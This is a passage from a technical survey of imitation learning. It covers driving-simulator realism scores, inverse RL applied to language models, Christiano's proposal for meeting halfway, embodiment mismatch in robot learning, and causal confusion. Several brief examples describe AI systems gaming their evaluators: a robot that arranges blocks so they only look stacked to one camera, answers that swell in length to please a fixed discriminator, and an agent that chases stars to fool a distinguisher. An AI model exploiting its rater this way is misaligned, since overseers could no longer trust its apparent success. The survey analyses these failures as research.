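| SMART, trained on human driving | 0.534 | 0.830 | 0.949 | 0.805 |
| Policy trained by self-play | 0.319 | 0.789 | 0.938 | 0.737 |
| Random policy | 0.214 | 0.657 | 0.408 | 0.485 |

A feature's influence on a comparison is its weight multiplied by how much the policies differ on it, so the stated weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter most. Map-based features carry about a third of the weight but account for half of the gap between the random policy and human driving, because the random policy is so bad at staying on the road. The self-play policy and SMART both stay on the road, so map-based features hardly separate them. Two thirds of the gap between these two policies comes from the kinematic features,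 which carry about a fifth of the weight.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART got the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with a little human data and 0.68 for pure self-play. Collisions carried 25 per cent of the weight in that score, but SMART still ranked first despite colliding more often and completing its task less often than the self-play policies.

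Cornelisse tested the collision component by inserting artificial collisions into 32 identical runs of recorded human driving, which scored 0.82 without them. Adding one collision to every run lowered the score to 0.57, a loss equal to the component's full weight. Adding a collision at every moment of a single run hardly changed the score. The component depends only on whether a run contains a collision, so it gives no extra weight to repeated or severe ones.

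Cornelisse also found errors in the recordings. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 per cent of the recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3 per cent included driving off the road. She thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling mistakes. When she removed every collision and off-road event from the human trajectories and left the rest unchanged, they scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The ranking is approximate, because her scenes came from the training data and the leaderboard uses test data. But it shows that a large weight on collisions rewards matching the recorded collisions rather than driving safely. She recommends making safety a hard constraint and measuring human-likeness separately. That suits a policy that will drive a real car, but a traffic simulator is a harder case, because engineers may want it to reproduce the mistakes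 that people really make.

Ahmadi and colleagues trained a simulator directly on the realism score. The score is calculated for a group of runs, so they worked out each run's contribution by recalculating the score without that run. They gave the run a higher reward if the score fell when it was left out. On the test set, this training raised the realism score of a version of SMART from 0.7824 to 0.7867, just above the 0.7861 of the next-best model in their comparison.

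Training on the realism score raised it from 0.7804 to 0.7830 on the validation set. A reward for staying close to the recorded path left the score almost unchanged, at 0.7801, and a reward based only on collisions and off-road driving lowered it to 0.7786. But training on the realism score also slightly increased the average distance between the real path and the closest of the 32 simulations, from 1.302 to 1.315 metres.

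Differences between the top models on the leaderboard are smaller than the effect of some scoring choices. Ahmadi and colleagues gave older models full marks for red lights because earlier versions of the score didn't include them. One of these models, VBD, scores 0.7375 in their table and 0.7200 in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), and the whole difference is in the map-based group. Hwang and colleagues have since reported first place on the test set. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a proxy for realism and that its flaws may partly explain why results have levelled off.

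### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Waymo chose both the features and the weights. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, chose only the features and inferred the weights from the demonstrations. Despite the title, their demonstrators were language models. GPT-5.1 wrote answers for adults and for children, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote answers for a second dataset, UltraFeedback.

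Their method reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five automatically detected topics, and the answer's length. Training then works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations and answers from the current policy, and calculate the eight features of each.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the two sets apart. It is a logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 terms.
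3. Reward each new answer with the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to its being a demonstration.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
5. Retrain the discriminator on recent answers and repeat.

An engineer can read the weights off this discriminator much more easily than off GAIL's neural network, but it is a narrower test. Wiliński and colleagues show that the discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when the policy's averages for all 44 terms match the demonstrations'. The features then have the same means, variances and correlations, but nothing more is guaranteed, as in Taylor's bell-curve example. If half the demonstrations had 400 tokens and half had 600, answers spread in a bell curve around 500 could pass.

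The table shows how closely the policies matched the demonstrations before and after this training. The feature distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the joint distributions of the eight features and is zero when they are identical. AUC is the probability that the discriminator rates a random demonstration above a random answer from the policy, so 0.5 means it can't tell them apart. Qwen and Gemma are small open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

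| Policy and data | Starting model | Feature distance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two audiences | Original | 0.065 → 0.020 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| Gemma, two audiences | Original | 0.154 → 0.138 | 0.81 → 0.80 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | Original | 0.028 → 0.006 | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| Qwen, two audiences | Fine-tuned | 0.008 → 0.024 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Gemma, two audiences | Fine-tuned | 0.005 → 0.008 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
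| Qwen, UltraFeedback | Fine-tuned | 0.007 → 0.011 | 0.61 → 0.58 |

When applied to the original models, the method brought Qwen much closer to the demonstrations but barely moved Gemma, and all three policies remained distinguishable. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses log loss and no chosen features, already produced models close to the demonstrations on these eight features. Training these fine-tuned models further with the feature reward increased their distance from the demonstrations in all three cases.

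The answers improved even though the overall match got worse. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each policy's answers with those of the original model. For Qwen on the two audiences, the win rate excluding ties rose from 79.0 per cent after fine-tuning to 85.8 per cent after the additional training. For Gemma it rose from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent. The reward may have pushed the policies towards answers that the discriminator scored as especially typical of the demonstrators, so that they reproduced less of the demonstrators' full spread.

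Learning the weights wasn't always better than fixing them. Wiliński and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to maximise the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. This reduced Qwen's win rate to 73.8 per cent but raised Gemma's to 75.9 per cent, well above the result with learned weights.

The experiment with answer length shows why step 5 is necessary. The discriminator trained at the start gave length a positive weight for both audiences. With that discriminator fixed, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. AUC fell to 0.08, meaning the discriminator almost always rated the policy's answers above real demonstrations, yet the win rate was only 58.1 per cent. With retraining, answers ended at an average of 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8 per cent. To match the demonstrator,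 the policy must stop being rewarded for adding more of a feature once it has as much as the demonstrator, but a fixed positive weight keeps rewarding it.

A discriminator can also give weight to differences that nobody wanted the policy to copy. In a separate test, the discriminator told GPT-5.1's answers from those of a weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.875. The AUC was only 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstrators' instructions and one without. Much of the difference between the demonstrations and the weaker model's answers may have been GPT-5.1's general style rather than the behaviour specified in the instructions.

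Energy-based fine-tuning, a 2026 method that Wiliński and colleagues compare with their own, comes closer to Taylor's sum of scores. It matches the averages of many features taken from inside a frozen language model, and in practice it adds ordinary log loss to the objective. Fine-tuning a model first and then applying a feature reward also combines log loss with feature matching, but in sequence. The penalty in step 4 keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model in the respects that the eight features don't measure.

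## What counts as the closest match when exact copying is impossible?

The weights on features matter when a learner can't match all of them. A robot's arm, for example, may be slower than a person's or have fewer joints, so it couldn't copy everything the demonstrator does no matter how much data it had. The learner must then find the closest match, and different definitions of "closest" can lead to opposite behaviour.

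In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5 per cent. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, while it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

Christiano argues that the best imitation is a robot that always fails under many natural definitions of "best", including maximising the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimising the KL divergence between them, and making them as hard as possible to tell apart. The table lists a quick stack, a slow stack and a collapse as separate outcomes.

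| Robot's policy | Chance of the same outcome as the person | Total variation | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.59 |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | 0.25% | 0.95 | infinite | 0.66 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |

The policy that always fails has a reverse KL divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Any policy that ever stacks slowly has an infinite reverse KL, because the person never stacks slowly. Forward KL is infinite for all three policies because the robot can't stack quickly, so log loss can't rank them.

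Total variation gives Christiano's claim less support. The only outcome that the person and the robot can both produce is a collapse, which happens in 5 per cent of the person's attempts. Any robot that fails at least that often is at a distance of 0.95 from the person, so the robot that usually succeeds ties with the one that never does. An observer who sees one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, can identify its source 97.5 per cent of the time with either robot. But GAIL's objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is lowest for the robot that always fails.

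The ranking changes if the engineer measures only whether the blocks end up stacked. The slow robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time then matches the person exactly. The robot that always succeeds is at a total variation distance of 0.05, and the one that always fails is still at 0.95. This measure ignores time, so a robot that took an hour would match just as well if it had the same success rate.

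A compromise is to give partial credit for similar outcomes. An engineer might set a penalty of 0.1 for confusing a slow stack with a quick one, and 1 for confusing either with a collapse. The distance between two policies is the lowest average penalty for turning one distribution of outcomes into the other. The distance from the demonstrator is 0.95 for always failing, 0.095 for the 95/5 mixture and 0.145 for always stacking slowly. Total variation is the special case in which every confusion has a penalty of 1. Any lower penalty for the difference in speed breaks the tie in favour of the mixture.

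Christiano concludes that the copycat approach has no easy, principled solution to this problem. A copycat is appealing because it never does anything its user wouldn't do, but here the engineer wants the robot to do something the person never does. Partial credit can produce the right behaviour, but only because the engineer has already judged that a slow stack is nearly as good as a quick one.

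### Returning to a goal or a rating

Even with partial credit, the mixture is closer to the person than a robot that always succeeds. An engineer who wants the blocks stacked would prefer the robot that always succeeds, which is a reason to maximise something instead of matching the person. Christiano describes two ways to do this. The robot can maximise success at the task, using a goal inferred from the demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Or it can maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. If the rater gives 10 points for a quick stack, 9 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse, the robot would always stack slowly.

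He considers this a sensible response, and the only one that was well understood when he wrote. But the robot will exploit any error in the goal or the rating. For example, if the rater judges the stack from a single camera, the robot may learn to line the blocks up one behind another so that they look stacked from that angle.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes the dilemma this creates. Optimising for a person's approval seems suited to weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, while direct imitation seems suited to very capable ones, which can do it. Real systems are likely to be very capable in some respects and worse than people in others, so they may be able to manipulate a user they can't imitate.

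### Changing the demonstration

Christiano's proposal is that the human should do the task in a way that is easy to imitate. It involves three parties: Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI system that is learning the task; and Eva, another AI system that acts as the distinguisher. Training works as follows:

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the attempts and guesses who made each one. Her training rewards correct guesses.
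3. Arthur adjusts his behaviour to look more like Hugh's. He receives no other information about the task.
4. Hugh adjusts his behaviour to look more like Arthur's, but he must still complete the task every time.
5. They repeat this until Eva can't tell them apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can't make any further progress.

GAIL has counterparts to the first three steps, but its demonstrations stay fixed. Step 4 is the addition.

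Suppose Hugh at first stacks the blocks in 3 seconds and Arthur always knocks them over. Hugh can't copy the collapses, because he has to complete the task, but he can slow down to 10 seconds. Eva still recognises his attempts, since only his blocks are standing at the end. But Arthur is able to stack the blocks at this slower pace, and once he does, Eva can no longer tell their attempts apart. If Hugh still failed 5 per cent of the time, Arthur would learn to fail just as often.

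In this game, Arthur learns only to pass for Hugh, not to achieve a result in the world. Hugh alone decides how to do the task. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely than with a system that maximises a goal.

The price is that Arthur can learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's. Roughly, the intersection can do a task if both of them can do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. The precise definition considers every way of dividing the methods for a task into two sets, H and A. The intersection can do the task if Eva can't learn a division in which

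- Hugh can't learn to do the task by any method in A, and
- Arthur can't learn to do it by any method in H.

Blocks can be stacked by a quick method or a slow one. If Eva puts the slow method in A, Hugh can use it, and if she puts it in H, Arthur can. No division of the methods separates Hugh from Arthur, so the intersection can stack blocks. In Christiano's example of movement, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Eva can put walking in H and crawling in A, and neither of them can use the method in the other's set. The intersection therefore can't move, even though both Hugh and Arthur can.

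The intersection also depends on what Eva can observe. If she saw only whether each of them had arrived, she couldn't tell walking from crawling, so Arthur could learn to reach the destination. A distinguisher that observes less therefore lets the learner do more tasks but guarantees less about how it does them.

### What the distinguisher has to provide

Eva must at least be able to tell success from failure. Hugh always succeeds, so if Arthur fails, she can identify him by the failure, which gives him a reason to change. If she can't see whether the blocks are standing, Arthur may never learn to stack them.

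Hugh also needs to understand how Eva identifies him, or he won't know what to change. Christiano suggests giving Hugh detailed feedback so he can learn by trial and error, giving him a model he can inspect directly, or training Eva to explain her judgements.

In another example on Arbital, a person is teaching an agent to play a video game, and the score is among the features that Eva can see. The person sometimes collects a star, which the agent can't learn to do. Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The agent then spends its time chasing stars and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the person.

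Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can optimise any weighted sum of features as well as the human can, which rules out cases where exact copying is impossible. Without that assumption, their algorithm can fail, although a policy from an earlier round may happen to score well.

Christiano proposes that the person look at Eva's rule and stop collecting stars. With a linear classifier, the person might read the rule off the weights. They then play for the highest score they can get without stars, and Eva trains again. The next rule may be harder to get around. For example, the person and the agent may take very different paths through the game, and the person may be unable to move as the agent does. The person could instead give an AI-controlled character instructions such as "move to this point", so that the movements look like an AI's while the strategy is human.

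Eva also has to train against all of Arthur's past strategies. If she trained only against his latest one, he could return to an old trick as soon as she had forgotten it, and the two could keep repeating the same strategies. Experience with similar adversarial methods suggests that she and Arthur should be roughly equal in ability.

Playing every round with a human would take a lot of work, so Christiano proposes playing the game only occasionally once the system is in use. Arthur normally chooses an action and carries it out. Now and then the system pauses before he acts, and Hugh, who hasn't seen Arthur's choice, consults Eva and chooses his own action. Eva then guesses which action is whose. She gains a point if she is right and loses one if she is wrong, and Arthur's score is the opposite of hers. Arthur chooses each action as if this check were going to happen.

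Christiano presents all this as a proposal and reports no experiments. But he points out that something similar already happens informally, because researchers choose tasks their systems can perform and demonstrate them in ways the systems can copy.

### When the learner has a different body

The block-stacking robot differs from the person mainly in speed, but other learners may have no equivalent for some of the demonstrator's movements. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, describe the correspondence problem as finding actions for one's own body that lead through subgoals corresponding to those in the demonstrator's behaviour. They point out that exact copying is almost never possible, even between similar bodies, because they differ at least in where they are or when they act.

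A correspondence pairs the demonstrator's states and action sequences with the learner's. Corresponding actions that start from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. The pairing need not be one-to-one. Dolphins that imitated people, for example, used their tails for human legs. It also need not be complete, so a robot without legs can still copy a person waving.

Many correspondences may satisfy the condition, so the learner needs a way to choose. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide the behaviour into k stages and add up an error for each:

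total error = sum over i of d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ))

Here yᵢ and tᵢ are the demonstrator's state and actions at stage i, xᵢ and sᵢ are the learner's, and d measures how much the two differ. If d ignores states, the learner has to match only the actions. This is called mimicry. If d ignores actions, the learner has to reach the same states but can do so by any means. This is called emulation. With k = 1, only the end result counts.

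Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, give the example of a robot learning to paint walls by watching a human painter. The robot could copy every brush stroke, or it could throw a bucket of paint at the wall, which achieves the same effect if only covering the wall counts. They suggest also checking that the windows and carpet are clean, which would probably rule out throwing the paint.

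One study of how to choose the closest match uses chess pieces as learners with different bodies. The demonstrator is a queen, and another piece tries to copy her walk around an otherwise empty board. Suppose she moves three squares east. A rook can make the same move, and a king can make it in three steps. A bishop that starts on the same square as the queen can't reach her new square, because it is a different colour. The bishop can reach the square next to hers by moving one square north-east and one south-east.

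A knight can land exactly on the queen's square, three squares to its east, in three jumps: two east and one north, the same again, then one west and two south. But the researchers' basic method accepts only moves that bring the knight closer to its target. The first jump leaves it diagonally next to the queen's square, and it would have to move further away before it could land there, so the basic method never finds the route. The result therefore depends on how the learner searches as well as on what its body can do. The researchers' fuller method, ALICE, searches the learner's past moves for sequences that produced the right displacement, and can find the knight's exact route.

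The closest match also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a queen moves one square diagonally and a rook tries to copy the move. If distance is the number of squares east or west plus the number north or south, the rook starts at a distance of 2 and matches the queen in two moves. If distance is the larger of those two numbers, the rook starts at a distance of 1 and stays where it is, because no single move brings it closer.

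The number of stages at which the learner is compared with the demonstrator can have an equally large effect. If the queen moves three squares east and then three back, a learner that only has to match the queen's final position can score perfectly by standing still, while one that has to match the position after each move must also go east and return.

In *Like Me?*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn argued that imitation succeeds if and only if it achieves corresponding effects. But they allowed a sequence of effects to count, as in dance, and noted that whether an attempt is judged successful depends on the chosen criteria. The claim is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, because someone who cares about each step of a dance can list every step as an effect.

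### Staying close to a demonstrator with other abilities

In *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, Chen, Monfort and colleagues separate predicting the demonstrator from imitating them. The learner first estimates where the demonstrator would go in a new situation. It then chooses the actions within its own body's abilities that minimise a loss, which the engineer must supply, such as the average distance between its position and the demonstrator's.

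Recordings don't fully determine what the demonstrator would do, so Chen and colleagues plan for the worst case. They set up a game in which an opponent chooses the demonstrator's policy to maximize the learner's loss, but can only choose policies that match the recorded feature expectations. The learner picks the policy that does best against this opponent. If the true demonstrator's policy is among the opponent's options, the learner's expected loss can't exceed the value of the game.

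The experiments used simulated robots crossing a grid of 81 squares. In one, the demonstrator always moved as intended, but the learner did so only 50 to 90 per cent of the time. In another, the learner had to go around 20 to 60 obstacles that the demonstrator could pass through. In all these settings, the method stayed closer to the demonstrator than maximum margin planning, an earlier way of inferring rewards.

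If closeness is measured by total distance over all steps, the closest match can still be a learner that never reaches the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator has stepped over a wall and stopped two squares from the learner, which can't climb and needs 12 steps to go round. If the learner waits, its distance is 2 at every step. If it goes round, its distances add up to about 39, because it first has to move away. With 15 steps left, waiting gives a total of 30, so it is the closer match. With 40 steps left, waiting gives a total of 80, so going round is closer. An engineer who always wants the learner to arrive has to include a reward for arriving in the loss.

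### From human hands to robot grippers

Christiano suggests having the person operate the AI system by remote control, so that the demonstrations have the same format as the system's own outputs. In robotics this also guarantees that the robot can perform every demonstrated movement. But operating a robot takes skill and time, so many researchers now record people doing the task with their own hands or a hand-held gripper. These recordings are easier to collect but may contain movements that the robot can't make.

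Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, built a working version of meeting halfway. A person demonstrates a task with a hand-held gripper shaped like the robot's. The system has already learned two models from the robot's own movements. One estimates which command would take the robot from one recorded position to the next, and the other predicts where the robot would actually end up after that command. The feasibility of a movement at each moment is

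f = average over six coordinates of exp(−|predicted − demonstrated|/σ)

Three of the coordinates give position and three give orientation, and σ sets how much error the measure allows. f is 1 if the robot would end up exactly where the person did. The handle vibrates when the person moves too fast or goes outside the robot's range, and afterwards a colour-coded display shows which parts of the movement were infeasible. Training also gives less weight to any infeasible movements that remain.

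The average f can be high even when the robot matches one coordinate very poorly. If it can match five coordinates perfectly but can't get close on the sixth, f is still about 0.83.

In a test with 15 participants and two tasks, the method performed more than 3.2 times as well as learning without feasibility feedback. The participants changed their movements to suit the robot, as Hugh does for Arthur. But the feedback here depends on whether the robot could reproduce the movement, so the method doesn't need a distinguisher to classify whose movement it looks like.

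The robot's abilities can also grow during training. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) estimates feasibility from what the robot has experienced so far. As the robot learns new movements, the method adds demonstrations it would have rejected earlier.

If nobody can ask the demonstrators to change, the learning method has to determine how closely to copy each recorded action. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a classifier trained to distinguish human actions from robot actions. It uses a diffusion policy, a network that learns to remove random noise added to recorded movements. Heavy noise hides the details of a movement and leaves only its outline.

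Suppose a person and a robot hold an object at points 2 centimetres apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the best possible classifier can tell from one noisy measurement which of them is holding the object 84 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, it is right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Even with that much noise, it could tell which of two shelves 60 centimetres apart a hand was reaching for 93 per cent of the time. The larger noise therefore hides the difference in grip while preserving the choice of shelf.

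For each human action, Pace and colleagues find the lowest noise level at which a classifier gives at least a 50 per cent probability that the action came from a robot. They then train the policy on that action only at that noise level and above. If a person picks up a pan from above, as the robot could, the policy learns the movement in detail. If the person grips the pan from the side in a way the robot can't, the policy learns only roughly where the pan should go.

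The tests covered five tasks, each with 5 robot demonstrations and 100 human ones. Simply mixing the two gave little or no improvement over the robot demonstrations alone, and sometimes made the policy worse. The method improved average success by 16 per cent over simple mixing and over removing unsuitable demonstrations by hand. Each result is based on only 10 attempts per task.

Other methods drop the demonstrator's actions altogether. *Demo-JEPA* (2026) treats a video as a series of states to reach, and the robot plans its own actions to reach them.

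In *LIDEA*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep the human movements but remove visible differences between the human and robot bodies. They delete the human hand and the robot arm from the three-dimensional images and insert the same virtual gripper in both. They also train the system to process images of hands and grippers in similar ways. The table shows the results on a stacking task with 20 robot and 72 human demonstrations.

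| Three-dimensional images used in training | Grasped the object | Placed it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and robot arm both replaced | 86% | 80% |
| Only the robot arm replaced | 66% | 60% |
| Only the hand replaced | 53% | 53% |
| Neither replaced | 40% | 40% |

With neither replaced, a policy trained with human data did about 10 percentage points worse than one trained on robot demonstrations alone. Xu and colleagues report that when both were replaced, human demonstrations could substitute for up to 80 per cent of the robot ones across their tasks.

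The evidence that the robot can learn something new from people is weaker. The robot had practised folding a blue towel and was tested on a pink one, with a blue towel nearby as a distraction. Adding human demonstrations with the new arrangement raised the rate of complete success from 18 to 27 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 11 attempts, which would make the improvement one extra success.

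Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a human hand is a poor fit for a two-fingered gripper. The virtual gripper has only a position, an orientation and an opening width, so if a person turns a screw by rolling it between finger and thumb, for example, the separate finger movements are lost from the data before training begins.

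## How do a learner's inputs and internal representation affect what it copies?

A policy does worse without information that its task depends on, but extra information can also make it worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of two networks that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which only happens once the car is already braking.

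This problem is known as causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what causes it.

### Relying on the wrong cue

A test on held-out recordings may not reveal causal confusion. Suppose a car records a driver ten times a second for an hour, and she brakes 100 times. A policy that always repeats her previous action is wrong only when she starts or stops braking, so it makes 200 errors in 36,000 samples and is right 99.4 per cent of the time. When the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action instead of hers, so if it sets off with the brake released, it never brakes.

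De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one network the previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. A second network with the same architecture didn't get this input. Both networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but the network with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never caught up. In Pong, it predicted the demonstrator's actions better but scored fewer points.

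They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two policies, only one of which received the car's recent path as input. That policy predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely between runs.

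Their remedy is to find out which inputs the policy should use:

1. Train one network to imitate the demonstrator with many different subsets of the inputs, by hiding a random subset at each training step.
2. Run the network with different subsets and record the total reward for each. Alternatively, ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most.
3. Estimate from these results how much each input helps or hurts, and try the more promising subsets next.

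With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so step 3 estimates each input's effect separately. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the number. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method needed tens of trial runs to recover most of the lost performance, while GAIL needed about 1,500. Questioning the demonstrator also worked on the control tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, but it didn't help in the Atari games.

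Unlike behavioural cloning, the remedy requires either trial runs with a reward or a live demonstrator who can answer questions. It also works less well when the inputs don't separate the true cause from the misleading cue. When the researchers scrambled one task's inputs so that each mixed the two, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the demonstrator.

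The demonstrations in these tests came from computer programs, but recordings of people also contain the correlations between successive actions that give rise to causal confusion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the correlation by a hidden common cause, such as a road hazard that makes the driver brake and thereby turns on the light. Later researchers have proposed other remedies, such as *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look.

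The same problem occurs when people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues, who trained reward functions on pairwise preferences in three robot tasks. The learned rewards relied on the wrong features even with many comparisons.

### A context that only the demonstrator sees

Sometimes the demonstrator acts on information that the learner lacks. A driver may know from the weather forecast that the roads are icy. Her car doesn't have the forecast, but it could infer the ice from the way its wheels slip. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study problems where the hidden fact stays the same throughout a task and the learner gets more evidence about it as the task goes on.

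In their simplest example, one of five levers is correct. The demonstrator knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but it gets positive or negative feedback after each pull, and the feedback is sometimes wrong. A sensible learner would try several levers and settle on the one with the best results. A cloned policy may instead pick a lever at random and keep pulling it. In one setting, the policy chose the correct lever only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 pulls.

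The policy does this because it treats its own past actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them. In the recordings, every pull came from someone who knew the correct lever, so earlier pulls were good evidence about which lever was correct. A policy trained only on recordings therefore weighs each lever c by

P(c) × product over past pulls of [P(pull | c) × P(feedback | pull, c)]

where P(pull | c) is the probability that the demonstrator would make that pull if c were correct. A learner that accounts for having chosen the pulls itself leaves this factor out.

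Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time, and the feedback is right 80 per cent of the time. The policy pulls lever A at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that A is correct is now 6 per cent, but the policy acts as if it were 69 per cent. If it pulls A again and gets negative feedback again, its estimate rises to 95 per cent.

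More reliable feedback can break the cycle. If the feedback were right 99 per cent of the time, the first negative result would reduce the policy's estimate for A to 8 per cent, and the policy would probably try another lever. The policy gets stuck when the false evidence from its own actions outweighs the feedback. This explains why a small change in either error rate could turn success into failure, as Swamy and colleagues found. It also explains why a demonstrator who pulls the wrong lever more often can be safer to clone, since a past pull is then weaker evidence that the lever is correct.

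Interaction during training, whether with a live demonstrator (as in DAgger) or only with the environment (as in GAIL), can cure the problem because it exposes the learner to the results of its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that either kind of learner eventually matches the demonstrator's average reward per step if three conditions hold:

- The history reveals enough about the hidden context. If the feedback is right exactly half the time, for example, no method can identify the correct lever.
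- The learner's class contains a policy that can use this history to match the demonstrator in the long run, and training finds it.
- The learner can recover from the mistakes it makes before it has worked out the context.

For learners trained only on recordings, the corresponding bound adds up errors from the whole task, including early ones. The researchers prove that in some problems, early mistakes keep hurting the learner's performance even if its measured error on the demonstrator's recordings shrinks to zero.

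They also tested two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The demonstrators were trained policies that could observe the target. One learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and another observed the target after 200 steps. Access to the last five steps made behavioural cloning perform worse on both tasks. It didn't sharply reduce DAgger's performance, and it eventually helped DAgger predict the demonstrator's actions.

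These experiments didn't involve people, but a human driver often understands more about a scene than a car's sensors capture. Swamy and colleagues cite several driving projects in which cloned policies repeated their own steering, braking or acceleration. They also argue that methods that try to correct this from recordings alone can't offer strong guarantees.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

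People can help a learner tell relevant features from irrelevant ones, but they may find it hard to list the features they care about. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show a person three trajectories and ask the easier question of which two are most alike.

Suppose a driver stops at every red light on two trips but hums on only one of them. On a third trip, she hums and runs a red light. Asked which two trips are most alike, someone who cares about safety will probably pick the first two. The answer suggests that red lights matter more than humming, although nobody has named either feature.

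A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, which is its representation of that trajectory. Training tries to put the two similar trajectories, 1 and 2, closer to each other than either is to the third:

loss = max(d(1,2) − d(1,3) + α, 0) + max(d(1,2) − d(2,3) + α, 0)

d is the squared distance between two representations, and α is the margin by which the similar pair should be closer than the other pairs. For example, if α is 1 and the distances are d(1,2) = 4, d(1,3) = 2 and d(2,3) = 6, the loss is 3 + 0 = 3. Training then moves the representations of trajectories 1 and 2 closer together and pushes that of 3 away from 1.

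The learner can then use this representation to learn what a particular person wants. Bobu and colleagues show the person pairs of trajectories, ask which trajectory in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. The same representation can work for people who want different things. For example, one person may want a robot to carry coffee far from a laptop, while another wants the coffee kept close to it so the rest of the table stays clear. Both preferences depend on the distance between the coffee and the laptop.

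The researchers first used simulated people who judged similarity by four known features. In one task, each trajectory of a robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. They compared SIRL with representations learned by compressing the trajectories or from preferences, and with a network with random weights. With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL predicted the four features best and led to the most accurate reward functions. With only 100 questions, it had no advantage on the robot arm.

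The representations learned from preferences were often worse than the random network. The researchers suggest that these representations had picked up features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data, which would be another case of causal confusion.

The researchers then asked ten people to answer 100 similarity questions each about the robot arm. The learned representation predicted the two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, about twice as well as a random network. It also improved predictions of the participants' preferences, though by less than in the simulations. The improvement was almost the same for people whose answers were not used in training, so a representation learned from one group may be useful for others.

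The study is weaker evidence that the method can discover features nobody has named, because the researchers told participants which two features mattered. Most participants also had a technical background. Some found it hard to compare trajectories that differed in both features, and some said their judgements changed with the viewing angle. People who have to decide whether height or distance matters more are also expressing a preference, so their similarity answers may be less neutral than the method assumes.

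### Copying style without accuracy

A language model can copy how a demonstrator answers without acquiring the knowledge behind the answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on answers from ChatGPT, so the demonstrator was another model rather than a person. The largest training set contained 150 million tokens of varied conversations.

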